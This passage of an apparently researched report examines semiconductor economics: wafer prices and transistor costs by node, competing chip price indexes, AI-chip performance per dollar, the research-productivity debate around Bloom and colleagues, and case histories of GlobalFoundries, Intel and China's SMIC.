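| 3 nm, lower reports | $18,000–20,000 | HWCooling |
| 3 nm, higher reports | $25,000–27,000 | TrendForce |
| 2 nm | About $30,000 | TrendForce |
| A16 (1.6 nm) | $45,000, rumoured | Tom's Hardware |

In CSET's model, a 5 nm wafer costs 1.8 times as much as a 7 nm wafer and holds about 1.8 times as many copies of the same large chip. The chip therefore costs almost the same at both nodes, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. That fits the claim of a flat cost per transistor, but Jones (2020), whose company sells a rival model, disputed CSET's capital cost per wafer in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. The gap between CSET's figure and Jones's own was wider at finer nodes.

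Whether 2 nm lowers the cost per transistor depends on which 3 nm wafer price is right. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, the median Epoch AI uses, the $30,000 price of a 2 nm wafer is 50% higher, and density would have to rise by 50% to keep the cost per transistor level. If a 3 nm wafer costs $25,000 to $27,000, the increase is 10% to 20%. A density gain of nearly 20%, like the one TSMC expects from A14, would roughly offset the 10% to 20% increase but fall well short of offsetting the 50% one. Both 3 nm prices may be accurate, since TSMC's customers pay different amounts depending on their volume and contract terms.

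In Bajarin's private cost model, the cost per transistor clearly turns upward. A billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, where the plausible range is from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures. Part of the rise may be profit, because the model depends on wafer prices, which include TSMC's margin. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm processes face little or no competition and that the company was planning price increases of up to 10% to help pay for new fabs.

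Together, the estimates make it fairly clear that transistor costs stopped falling rapidly for most buyers somewhere between 28 nm and 14 nm. The evidence that costs have risen at the newest nodes is weaker, because it relies on rumoured prices and one unpublished model.

### Price indexes and why they disagreed

Economists have studied the same question using the prices that buyers pay. Processors keep changing, so to tell whether they got cheaper, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. They usually do this in one of two ways.

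A matched-model index tracks the price of each chip from one period to the next and averages the changes. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later introduces one that is 40% faster, also for $300. If Intel cuts the old chip's price to about $215, the index correctly falls. But if Intel keeps the old chip at $300, the index doesn't change, even though a buyer now gets 40% more speed for the same money.

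A hedonic index uses a regression instead. In its simplest form, fitted to the chips on sale in two neighbouring years, it is:

log price = a + b × log performance + d × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier) + error

The coefficient d measures the change in price that performance doesn't explain, and the quality-adjusted change is eᵈ − 1. A value of −0.54, for example, means prices fell by about 42%.

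The official US Producer Price Index, a matched-model index, showed processor prices falling nearly 50% a year in the early 2000s and hardly at all a decade later. Flamm built a hedonic index from Intel's list prices for desktop processors, controlling for features such as clock speed, number of cores, memory bandwidth and power use, and found a similar slowdown.

| Period | Flamm's index, change per year | Official index, change per year |
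| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2001 to April 2004 | −50% | −47% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | −10% | −25% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | −35% | −29% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | −13% | −11% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | −4% | −4% |

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel also used Intel's list prices in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017), but reached the opposite conclusion. Their preferred price index fell 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year.

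Byrne and colleagues start from a change in Intel's published prices. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its launch. For later models, the share fell to about 60%, and then to about 20%. Nobody outside Intel knows whether it stopped discounting old chips or only stopped publishing the discounts, but either way a matched-model index would miss most of the improvement. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only the prices from each chip's first four quarters. They measured quality solely by each chip's score on standard test programs. Clock speed was no longer a good measure because it had stalled around 2004, when chips ran too hot, while Intel kept raising performance in other ways.

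A rough check partly supports them. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while performance rose 29% a year after 2004, by a measure that counts the benefit of multiple cores. At those rates, the price per unit of performance falls 31% a year. That is slower than 42% but much faster than Flamm's figure for the years after 2010.

Flamm objects that a test score leaves out features that affect what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay for it, so the regression counts their effect as a fall in price. In a market Flamm simulated, the true price fell by $10, but a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. Flamm also cites Sawyer and So, who repeated the analysis of Byrne and colleagues and found a much slower decline once they added other chip features. To check whether list prices had diverged from actual prices,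 Flamm compared them with the retail prices of 163 processors and found no change in the relationship after 2006. But the retail data end in 2010, so they can't show what happened in the years when the two indexes differ most.

The indexes also measure somewhat different things. For a buyer who only wants calculations, performance per dollar is close to the right measure, and work by Byrne and colleagues suggests it kept improving well after clock speeds stalled. Flamm's index, which falls more slowly, fits better with the slowing decline in transistor costs. But it doesn't measure those costs directly, because Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when its rival AMD was weak, and may have kept savings it would once have passed on to buyers.

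Memory is a simpler product, and the slowdown is clear in its prices. Flamm finds that the price of DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked in HBM, usually fell by more than 20% to 30% a year before 2011 and was roughly flat for the next five years. This matters a good deal for AI chips because memory now makes up most of the spending on components.

### The trend for AI chips

Data on AI chips are newer and more relevant. Epoch AI found that their performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, or grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The dataset covers 24 chips. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, so chips that sell more count for more. Epoch AI (2026) still listed the same rate in November, although its sales data end in 2025.

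Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips after the H100. The trend is a weak guide to the next decade because it is fitted to just twelve quarters that include one big jump. The jump is visible in the scores of individual chips.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Price that Epoch AI used |
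| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.65 | Sale price |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Amazon's purchase cost |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Google's purchase cost |

How much of this improvement came from finer processes? Epoch AI doesn't divide its trend by cause, but a comparison across a longer period gives a rough idea. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times as well, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, or 13.6 times as many. The gain then splits into two factors:

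performance per dollar = transistors per dollar × performance per transistor

Transistors per dollar rose about 2.5-fold and performance per transistor about 15-fold, so most of the gain came from getting more work out of each transistor. This was mainly because Nvidia added circuits to its later chips that do only the matrix arithmetic AI needs. The split is approximate because a finer process also raises performance per transistor, by making transistors faster and less power-hungry, and because changes in Nvidia's margin affect transistors per dollar.

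TSMC makes both the H100 and Blackwell chips on versions of its 5 nm process, so almost none of the 2.3-fold improvement between the H100 and the Blackwell-based GB300 can have come from a finer node.

A chip can do more operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, but Epoch AI weights operations by the length of the numbers, which removes most of this advantage from the measured trend. The correction is imperfect, because a chip whose speed triples when the numbers are half as long still scores 50% higher. Buyers who can use short numbers gain more than the trend indicates. Between the P100, whose shortest format was 16 bits, and the GB300, whose shortest is 4, operations per dollar rose nearly 150-fold, four times the weighted gain of 37-fold. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only 32-bit operations, which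 leaves out any benefit from shorter formats.

Packaging is harder to classify. A lithography machine can print a chip only up to a certain size, and Blackwell exceeds this limit by joining two dies into one processor. This adds transistors without making them cheaper. Packaging also puts HBM close to the processor, which keeps the arithmetic circuits supplied with data. Epoch AI's measure doesn't capture this benefit because it uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, and many real workloads run well below those speeds when memory is slow.

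### Manufacturing cost and selling price

Most of these figures use the price of a chip, which can be several times what the chip costs to make. The two are connected by the seller's gross margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Bajarin puts gross margins for AI processors in the mid-70s. At 75%, a processor that sells for $30,000 costs $7,500 to make. If a $20,000 wafer yields 40 working processors, the wafer accounts for $500 of that cost. Moving to a $30,000 wafer with the same yield adds $250 per processor. Passing on that $250 would raise the price by less than 1%, while keeping the 75% margin would raise it by $1,000, or about 3%. The seller could also absorb the increase and leave the price unchanged. Economists call the share of a cost change that reaches the buyer the pass-through rate. It is 1 in a perfectly competitive market, but Flamm points out that it can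 be higher or lower where a few firms dominate.

Margins also explain much of the gap between Nvidia's chips and Google's in the table above. Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an H100 at what customers pay Nvidia. If Nvidia's margin on the H100 were 75%, an H100 valued at cost would score 4 instead of 1, compared with 5.88 for the TPU v6e. A company that designs its own chips can therefore get much more compute for its money without any advance in manufacturing, as long as it can get fab capacity and pay for the design.

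Prices can also rise while the technology improves. US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components received about 19% more for their products in May 2026 than in January, according to the FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices*. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with no more than 5.8% in any quarter of 2025, according to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis price index. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded in May that demand for chips had more than offset the price reductions from greater efficiency (CNAS, 2026). Epoch AI's series ends just before these increases, so the 49% rate may not have lasted through 2026.

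The rising cost of a transistor has so far made little difference to the price of compute for AI. Scarcity and margins affect the price much more, and better chip design has more than offset the higher cost of wafers. Buyers with thinner margins are less able to absorb higher costs. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018, saying that most of its customers had no plans to use one. Bajarin argues that without AI, the rising cost per transistor would have drastically slowed progress in leading-edge chips, since no earlier market was large and urgent enough to pay for that progress.

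## Research productivity: how much effort each improvement takes

Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from the 1970s into the 2010s, but they needed more and more research to do it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the pace of improvement stayed the same. By that estimate, the same amount of research produced one-eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971.

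Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If it had been constant for chips, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. Charles Jones had argued since 1995 that data for the whole economy contradict these models. Defenders of the models replied that productivity might still be constant within each product if the number of products was growing as fast as the number of researchers. He, Bloom and two colleagues chose chips as one of the products on which to test that reply.

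### What the study counted

For output, Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year. This is a continuously compounded rate, the kind economists usually quote, and it means a doubling every two years. (Compounded once a year, the same growth is 41%.)

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. It then divides each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of "effective researchers". If the industry spends $100 million when that average is $50,000, it has 2,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment. Dividing by income removes the rise in research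 costs that comes from the whole economy getting richer.

Many of these companies also do non-chip research, so the result depends on how much of each company's research budget is counted as chip research. Bloom and colleagues tried several rules for deciding this, using the share of a company's patents that were for semiconductors as a guide.

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Change per year |
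| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Each firm weighted by its share of chip patents | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | −5.6% |
| All research at chip firms, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% |
| Intel only, weighted by chip patents | 347-fold | −13.6% |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the research in the sample, so its budget grew enormously as the company grew.

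The headline estimate fell considerably before publication. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues gave a 75-fold rise, or about 10% a year. That same month, the economist Brad DeLong quoted a version with a 25-fold rise, in a comment discussed below. By September the figure was 18-fold, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept it when the *American Economic Review* published the study.

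The baseline probably includes a lot of research on other products. Chip patents made up 75% of Intel's total in 1970 and only 8% in 2010. The 8-fold estimate corrects for this, but Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), argue that it doesn't go far enough. They show how a few more assumptions could remove the rest of the rise:

- Semiconductor patents now also cover solar cells, sensors and other devices. If only half of the counted work is still relevant to Moore's law, the rise falls from 8-fold to 4-fold.
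- Talented people may have left for software. If the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, each might produce a quarter as many ideas, and the 4-fold rise disappears.
- If the companies became so old and bureaucratic that each researcher achieves half as much, ideas have actually become twice as easy to find.

Guzey and colleagues offer this as a test of how fragile the result is, but they think it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

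The adjustment for solar cells and sensors is reasonable, though the factor of two is a guess. The other two adjustments matter less for what money can buy. They might show that the remaining ideas are no harder to find, but anyone paying for chip research has to hire the available engineers and work mostly through existing companies, so if these achieve less, the money buys less. Dividing by wages should also correct for some of the loss of talent, because weaker researchers earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies less than ability, which would make the correction too small.

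The choice of companies is another weakness. The blog Nintil, which rechecked the data, doubts that firms such as Broadcom and Analog Devices belong in a study of Moore's law. It tried counting only TSMC and the toolmakers, whose work is closest to fitting more transistors onto silicon. Their research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015 while skilled wages nearly doubled, so effort rose about 8-fold, or more than 10% a year, which is faster than the baseline. Nintil treats this as a match for the study's 8-fold estimate, but the study's rise took 43 years. Nintil's figure probably overstates the industry's rise for the same reason as the Intel figure, since TSMC was much smaller in 1995.

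None of these checks eliminates the rise without assumptions that nobody has measured. A fair estimate of the increase is 8-fold to 26-fold. Nintil also reports that in 2020 Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method to companies in Germany and China and found falling research productivity in both countries, though not specifically in chips.

### Whether a steady percentage is the right yardstick

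DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to the idea that steady exponential growth is normal and anything less needs explaining. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its starting level. He found it odd that anyone would be surprised if going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a later comment on the same website, also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

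The same transistor counts can imply that research productivity rose or fell, depending on whether each idea is assumed to add a fixed number of transistors or a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Given an 18-fold rise in research effort, productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each adds a fixed percentage.

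Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In a reply to Guzey and colleagues, they ask whether anyone really believes that the same number of researchers, of constant quality, was working on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005.

Percentages are the better yardstick for a buyer of computing, though DeLong is right that the study doesn't show anything has gone wrong with chip research. The Intel 8008, an early processor, had 3,500 transistors. Adding another 3,500 would have doubled its count, but would raise the count of Nvidia's GB300, which has 208 billion, by less than two millionths of 1%. Doubling performance per dollar, however, halves the cost of a given amount of computing, whatever the starting point.

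Transistor count is also only a loose guide to a chip's usefulness. Bloom and colleagues chose it because it is the original form of Moore's law, and they mention performance per watt and cost as alternatives. Nintil points out that most other chip measures have slowed more than transistor counts, so using them would make the fall in productivity look worse. AI chips are an exception because their performance per transistor rose roughly 15-fold between 2016 and 2025, a gain that transistor counts leave out.

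### What a doubling of research would buy

Bloom and colleagues explain their findings with a model in which research gets harder as technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a slightly more general form, called an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder as A rises. Economists call this growing difficulty "fishing out", because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

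The exponent λ sets how much an increase in effort raises output at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas a year. If λ is below 1, they produce fewer than twice as many, for example because two companies solve the same problem separately, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 3/4, doubling the effort multiplies the output of ideas by 2^0.75, or about 1.68.

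Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main results and 3/4 in an appendix, where productivity falls 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. They expect λ to be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong stepping-on-toes effects across many studies, though not specifically for chips.

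Growth can hold steady only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. With effort growing 6.8% a year and transistor counts 35%, this gives:

β = λ × 0.068 ÷ 0.35

For λ = 1, β is about 0.2 for chips. Bloom and colleagues get 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 2.5 and 7.2 for nearly all their measures of crop yields. Chip research therefore has the weakest diminishing returns in their comparison. Its productivity fell quickly because effort rose so quickly, and effort rose because better chips were worth paying for.

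If the industry doubled its research effort today and kept it at twice the level it would otherwise have reached, then with λ = 3/4, growth would at first jump from 35% to about 59% a year, and transistor counts would double every 14 months instead of every 24. But the industry would use up the easier ideas sooner, so research would get harder and growth would fall back towards 35%. The industry would keep the lead it had gained, and solving the equation gives the size of that lead for different values of λ.

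| | λ = 1 | λ = 3/4 | λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth per year just after the doubling | 70% | 59% | 46% |
| Transistor count relative to no doubling, after 5 years | 3.7 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| After 10 years | 7.9 times | 5.2 times | 2.6 times |
| After 20 years | 17 times | 12 times | 5.1 times |
| After 50 years | 32 times | 28 times | 16 times |
| Eventually | 35 times | 35 times | 35 times |

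The eventual gain is the same in every column because λ cancels out. Growth is back at 35% once A^β has risen by as much as S^λ did, which was a factor of 2^λ. A has then risen by a factor of:

2^(λ/β) = 2^(0.35/0.068) ≈ 35

Research effort grows 6.8% a year, so it doubles about every ten years. An industry that doubles its effort today has the research force it would otherwise have had in ten years, and it eventually gets ten years ahead of schedule. At 35% a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 35.

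In the model, if research effort stopped growing today, growth in transistor counts would slow steadily but never stop. With λ = 3/4, the growth rate would halve in about 20 years, from a doubling every two years to a doubling every four. Over the first ten years, transistor counts would rise 17-fold, compared with 33-fold if effort kept growing.

The 35-fold gain depends on several assumptions. Research effort has to stay permanently at twice its old path, which keeps rising. The exponents have to remain constant far beyond the range of the data. Every part of the research mix has to double, including toolmakers' research. There can be no physical limit on the number of transistors. Finally, 35% and 6.8% have to be the right long-run rates, and the result is very sensitive to them because their ratio is an exponent. Replacing 6.8% with 4.8% a year, from the most cautious measure of the fall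 in productivity, raises the eventual gain to nearly 160-fold, while using 7.6% lowers it to 24-fold.

### How much of that return is real

The exponent of about 5 has some independent support. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 5.2 for this exponent, the ratio of λ to β, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The figure comes from a 2023 estimate by Davidson based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. GATE measures hardware by operations per dollar, so the agreement also suggests that the result doesn't depend on counting transistors. With an exponent between 4.3 and 7.1, doubling effort would eventually multiply operations per dollar by 20 to 137.

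But research effort depends on human researchers as well as money, so GATE lowers the exponent on research investment from λ = 0.4 to 0.14. With that exponent, doubling investment alone initially raises growth by only a tenth, from 27.5% to about 30% a year, and eventually multiplies operations per dollar by about 3.5. A research programme that can buy equipment but can't find more people gets a small fraction of the full return.

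Some of the extra money for research may also go to paying the same people more, just as extra money for chips can go to higher prices for the same chips. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a field as large as chip research, doubling spending may not double the real input, because it pushes up prices. If the extra demand raised engineers' pay by 40%, doubling spending would increase effort only 1.43-fold, and the eventual gain in the transistor model would fall from 35-fold to about 6-fold. Such a raise would hardly change the average graduate wage, which is the measure Bloom and colleagues use.

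In the equation, growth jumps as soon as effort doubles. But TSMC says a new node takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, so buyers would see little of the gain in the table's first five years.

Research in other fields also complicates the estimate of returns. Bloom and colleagues argue that help from fields such as materials science can't explain their result, because it would make chip research look more productive. That is correct if the help was constant or growing. But if part of the 35% a year came from outside research, doubling chip research alone would yield less than the formula implies, since the outside help wouldn't double with it.

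A more basic difficulty is that nobody has observed how fast chips would have improved with twice the research effort. Chip companies often treated Moore's law as a target and may have spent whatever it took to meet it. In that case, the historical data show what it cost to stay on schedule, and economists have to infer the cost of going faster from the model.

Statistics can't help much here. Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another a "naive" method, good only for rough estimates. They also find that in many fields, no available measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. The chip study can't settle this because it assumes that output grew by the same 35% every year, which leaves no variation in growth to compare with changes in effort.

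Different models can therefore fit the same history fairly well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers one in which ideas do not get harder to find and the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of research effort. In that model, a large rise in effort increases growth only a little, roughly as happened with chips, but constant effort sustains constant growth forever. In Bloom and colleagues' model, growth halves within about 20 years if effort is frozen. Nobody can tell from the chip data which model is right, because effort never stopped rising.

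### Slower progress since 2014

The study's data end in 2014, before TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm nodes, but later writers still rely on it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, repeats the 18-fold figure as the effort needed "today" and expects AI research to get harder in a similar way, unless AI takes over the research. The broader claim that research productivity is falling remains contested. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the literature has at least five ways of measuring research productivity, and that they don't rise and fall together.

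The assumption of 35% growth has become harder to defend. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that data on the price of computing are consistent with a slowdown in Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues say that any slowdown would reinforce their finding. It does mean that research productivity has fallen further, but it also lowers the return to extra research. Each of the two dies in a GB300 has about 6.8 times as many transistors as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which is growth of about 21% a year. If research effort has continued to grow at 6.8% a year, the exponent falls from about 5 to about 3, and a permanent doubling of effort eventually yields a gain of 8-fold or 9-fold instead of 35-fold. This rough calculation uses only two chips, but it is probably closer to what a funder could hope for now.

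Even that may be too much to expect from smaller transistors alone. To fit 35 times as many into the same area, engineers would have to stack them or shrink them to about a sixth of their present width and length. Even a 9-fold gain would mean shrinking them to a third. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that chips are nearing the atomic scale, where electrons leak through barriers by quantum tunnelling and the spacing of atoms sets a minimum size. It argues that physical limits and rising costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to separate. If the problem is cost, extra research spending still buys progress, but at a worse rate. Close to a physical limit, it buys almost none unless researchers find a different way to build chips. The idea production function doesn't include physical limits, so it can't be used to predict when progress will reach one.

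The industry also has to afford the research. At the study's rate, research effort grows 6.8% a year. Skilled wages rose by about 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2015, on the figures Nintil uses, so the research bill has to grow by about 10% a year to keep progress steady. In *The R&D Crisis redux*, Hutcheson (2025) recalls warning some 20 years earlier that spending on chip research was growing 12% a year while chip sales had been growing about 6%. He calculated that, at those rates, research and related engineering would take 40% of sales by 2020. The industry avoided this through collaboration and consolidation, which presumably also reduced the number of companies solving the same problems separately. Fewer companies are now left to merge, and Hutcheson thinks a similar moment may have arrived as early research begins on the 7 Å (0.7 nm) process.

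The AI boom has eased the problem for now. TSMC's revenue rose 36% in 2025, several times faster than the 10% a year needed to cover rising research costs. GATE puts current investment in hardware research at about $100 billion a year worldwide. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Five months of purchases at that rate would pay to double the research investment for a year, though doubling the number of trained engineers would be harder.

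## Case histories: firms and governments that tried to buy a place at the leading edge

Around 2002, roughly two dozen companies could make logic chips at 130 nm, then the leading edge. About six reached the 16/14 nm generation, two of them years late. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make chips at 2 nm or an equivalent node. (Counts differ a little because each company defines its nodes differently.) *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, as the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. In recent history, therefore, many companies have dropped out, a few have tried to catch up, and almost no newcomers have arrived.

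### How design and manufacturing separated

Fixed costs explain most of the decline, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a 2025 white paper by Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga for the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group. A fab has to run nearly full to pay for itself. At its full capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, the $28 billion fab in the earlier example costs about $9,300 per wafer over five years. A company whose products need only 10,000 wafers a month would pay about $47,000 per wafer. It could build a smaller fab, but developing the process would cost just as much.

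Until the 1980s, most chip companies designed and made their own products. Some then began selling spare capacity to other firms, which let a few companies design chips without owning a fab. These customers had to wait whenever the fab's owner was busy, and they risked having their ideas copied by a competitor. TSMC, founded in 1987, removed both problems by making only other companies' chips. Its founder, Morris Chang, recalled that many engineers at firms such as Texas Instruments wanted to start their own companies but couldn't raise the money for a fab. A foundry like TSMC let them pay for each wafer instead of building a fab.

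The arrangement also needed a standard way to pass designs between companies. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit (PDK), files that describe what the process can make and how each component will behave. Designers can then work without knowing the foundry's secrets. But they fit the chip closely to one process, so moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work. Apple split its orders between Samsung and TSMC for a time, and its chip team found managing both "nightmarish".

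A foundry with many customers fills its fabs more easily and processes more wafers, so its engineers find and fix defects sooner. Better yields then attract more customers, which makes the leader harder to catch. Costs were one cause of the split, and Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC*, a report from a venture investor, also points to cheaper manufacturing in Asia and the rapidly growing skill of Asian manufacturers.

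ICLE argues that leadership in this industry is temporary, because every node starts a new race that the previous winner can lose. It therefore warns regulators not to treat TSMC's large market share as proof of a monopoly. The lead has changed hands, most recently from Intel to TSMC, which is good evidence that an incumbent can lose its place. But each time the lead passed to a company that was already close to the front, while the number of contenders kept falling, so this history is poor evidence that a newcomer can buy a place at the leading edge.

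### IBM and GlobalFoundries

In October 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. The deal included two fabs, in New York and Vermont, along with thousands of patents and several thousand staff. IBM had to pay the buyer because the business was losing money and keeping it at the leading edge would mean paying for each new node. IBM sold too few chips to spread those costs. It kept its research laboratories and contracted with GlobalFoundries for a ten-year supply of server processors.

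GlobalFoundries was an attempt to buy a place at the leading edge. It began in 2009, when AMD separated its fabs from its design business and the government of Abu Dhabi provided the capital, which eventually came to more than $20 billion. The company built a large new fab in New York state but struggled to develop its own 14 nm process, so in 2014 it licensed Samsung's. The licensed process worked, and GlobalFoundries used it to make AMD's processors in volume.

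In August 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on its 7 nm process. ICLE says the company judged the risk of the investment too high for the likely return. AMD moved its leading-edge work to TSMC. IBM had a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries and had expected newer processes from it. IBM turned to Samsung instead, and in 2021 it sued GlobalFoundries for $2.5 billion. The two companies settled in January 2025.

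Leaving the race may have been a sound decision. ICLE notes that UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has stayed profitable for years on older nodes. But ICLE also cites estimates that TSMC's most profitable process in 2024 was 7 nm, the node that GlobalFoundries abandoned. Companies often earn the most from a fab after they have fully depreciated it, so a firm that skips a node gives up those later profits.

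### Intel's lost lead and its attempt to regain it

Intel had more money than its rivals and the best manufacturing in the industry, and it still fell behind at 10 nm, which arrived more than two years late. ICLE traces the failure to lithography. EUV machines weren't ready when Intel planned the node, so it chose to print each of the finest layers in several passes with older machines. The losses from the extra passes multiply. If a process adds 60 passes and each spoils 0.5% of the chips, 74% survive. If each spoils 1%, only 55% do. (The numbers are illustrative, as Intel has never published its own.)

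TSMC committed to EUV in 2014, when the masks still had far too many defects and nobody had a protective film that could withstand the light. This bet only partly explains why TSMC overtook Intel. ICLE treats it as the main reason, though it accepts that Intel's choice was reasonable given what was known. But TSMC's first 7 nm process, which went into volume production in 2018 and put it ahead, didn't use EUV either. TSMC introduced EUV a year later, in a revised version. Intel had also aimed for an unusually large 2.7-fold increase in density while changing the metal in some of its wiring. It seems to have attempted too many difficult changes at once, and a larger budget wouldn't have helped much with that.

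Intel spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2024, while TSMC spent $6.4 billion. The totals aren't directly comparable because Intel's also covers chip design, but the gap makes it hard to blame Intel's difficulties at the leading edge on a lack of funds.

In 2021 Intel set out to complete five nodes in four years and to become a foundry for other companies. Its accounts show about $75 billion of capital expenditure from 2022 to 2024, before government grants and partner contributions, compared with roughly $95 billion at TSMC. Intel cancelled one of the five nodes, 20A, as a product for foundry customers. The next, 18A, entered mass production in the last quarter of 2025, about the same time as TSMC's 2 nm process. ICLE reports that 18A was the first process from any foundry to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Intel has said that yields are improving but hasn't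 given a figure.

Intel had much less success finding customers. It shifted its focus away from selling 18A to outside companies because too few wanted it, and it said in 2025 that it might cancel the next node, 14A, unless a major customer signed up. That year the US government took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $5 billion and $2 billion. ICLE doubts that such money solves the main problem, because customers must trust a foundry to deliver on time and Intel has a record of delays. Many of those customers also sell chips that compete with Intel's.

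Intel's recovery is the strongest evidence among these cases that a firm can regain lost technical ground by spending money. But it took more than four years, and Intel started with tens of thousands of experienced staff and several working fabs.

### China's state funds and SMIC

China has committed more public money to chips than any other country in these cases. Its national investment fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, close to $100 billion in total at the exchange rates of the time. The fund invests across the whole industry, including memory and chipmaking tools, and local governments have added a great deal of their own money.

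Much of the local money was wasted. ICLE counts about a dozen failed fab projects, backed by provincial governments and investors, which used up an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without earning any revenue. That wide range may include budgets that the projects announced but never spent. The best-known failure is Hongxin (HSMC), which started in Wuhan in 2017, planning to spend 128 billion yuan. It hired a former head of research at TSMC as its chief executive and imported a lithography machine from ASML, then pledged the machine as security for a loan. It dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having produced a chip.

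Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, has done much better. It began 14 nm production in 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent. It had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML ship it. In 2020 the United States also restricted sales of American equipment to SMIC, so the company could no longer legally buy some of the tools it needed, however much it offered.

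SMIC kept using older lithography machines with multiple passes, the approach that had gone wrong for Intel. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose processor came from SMIC's 7 nm-class process, five years after TSMC reached that node. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates vary too much to be useful, but its accounts show capital expenditure of about $7.3 billion in 2024 on revenue of $8 billion. That is a capital intensity of around 90%, compared with 33% at TSMC, and no private company could sustain it for long.

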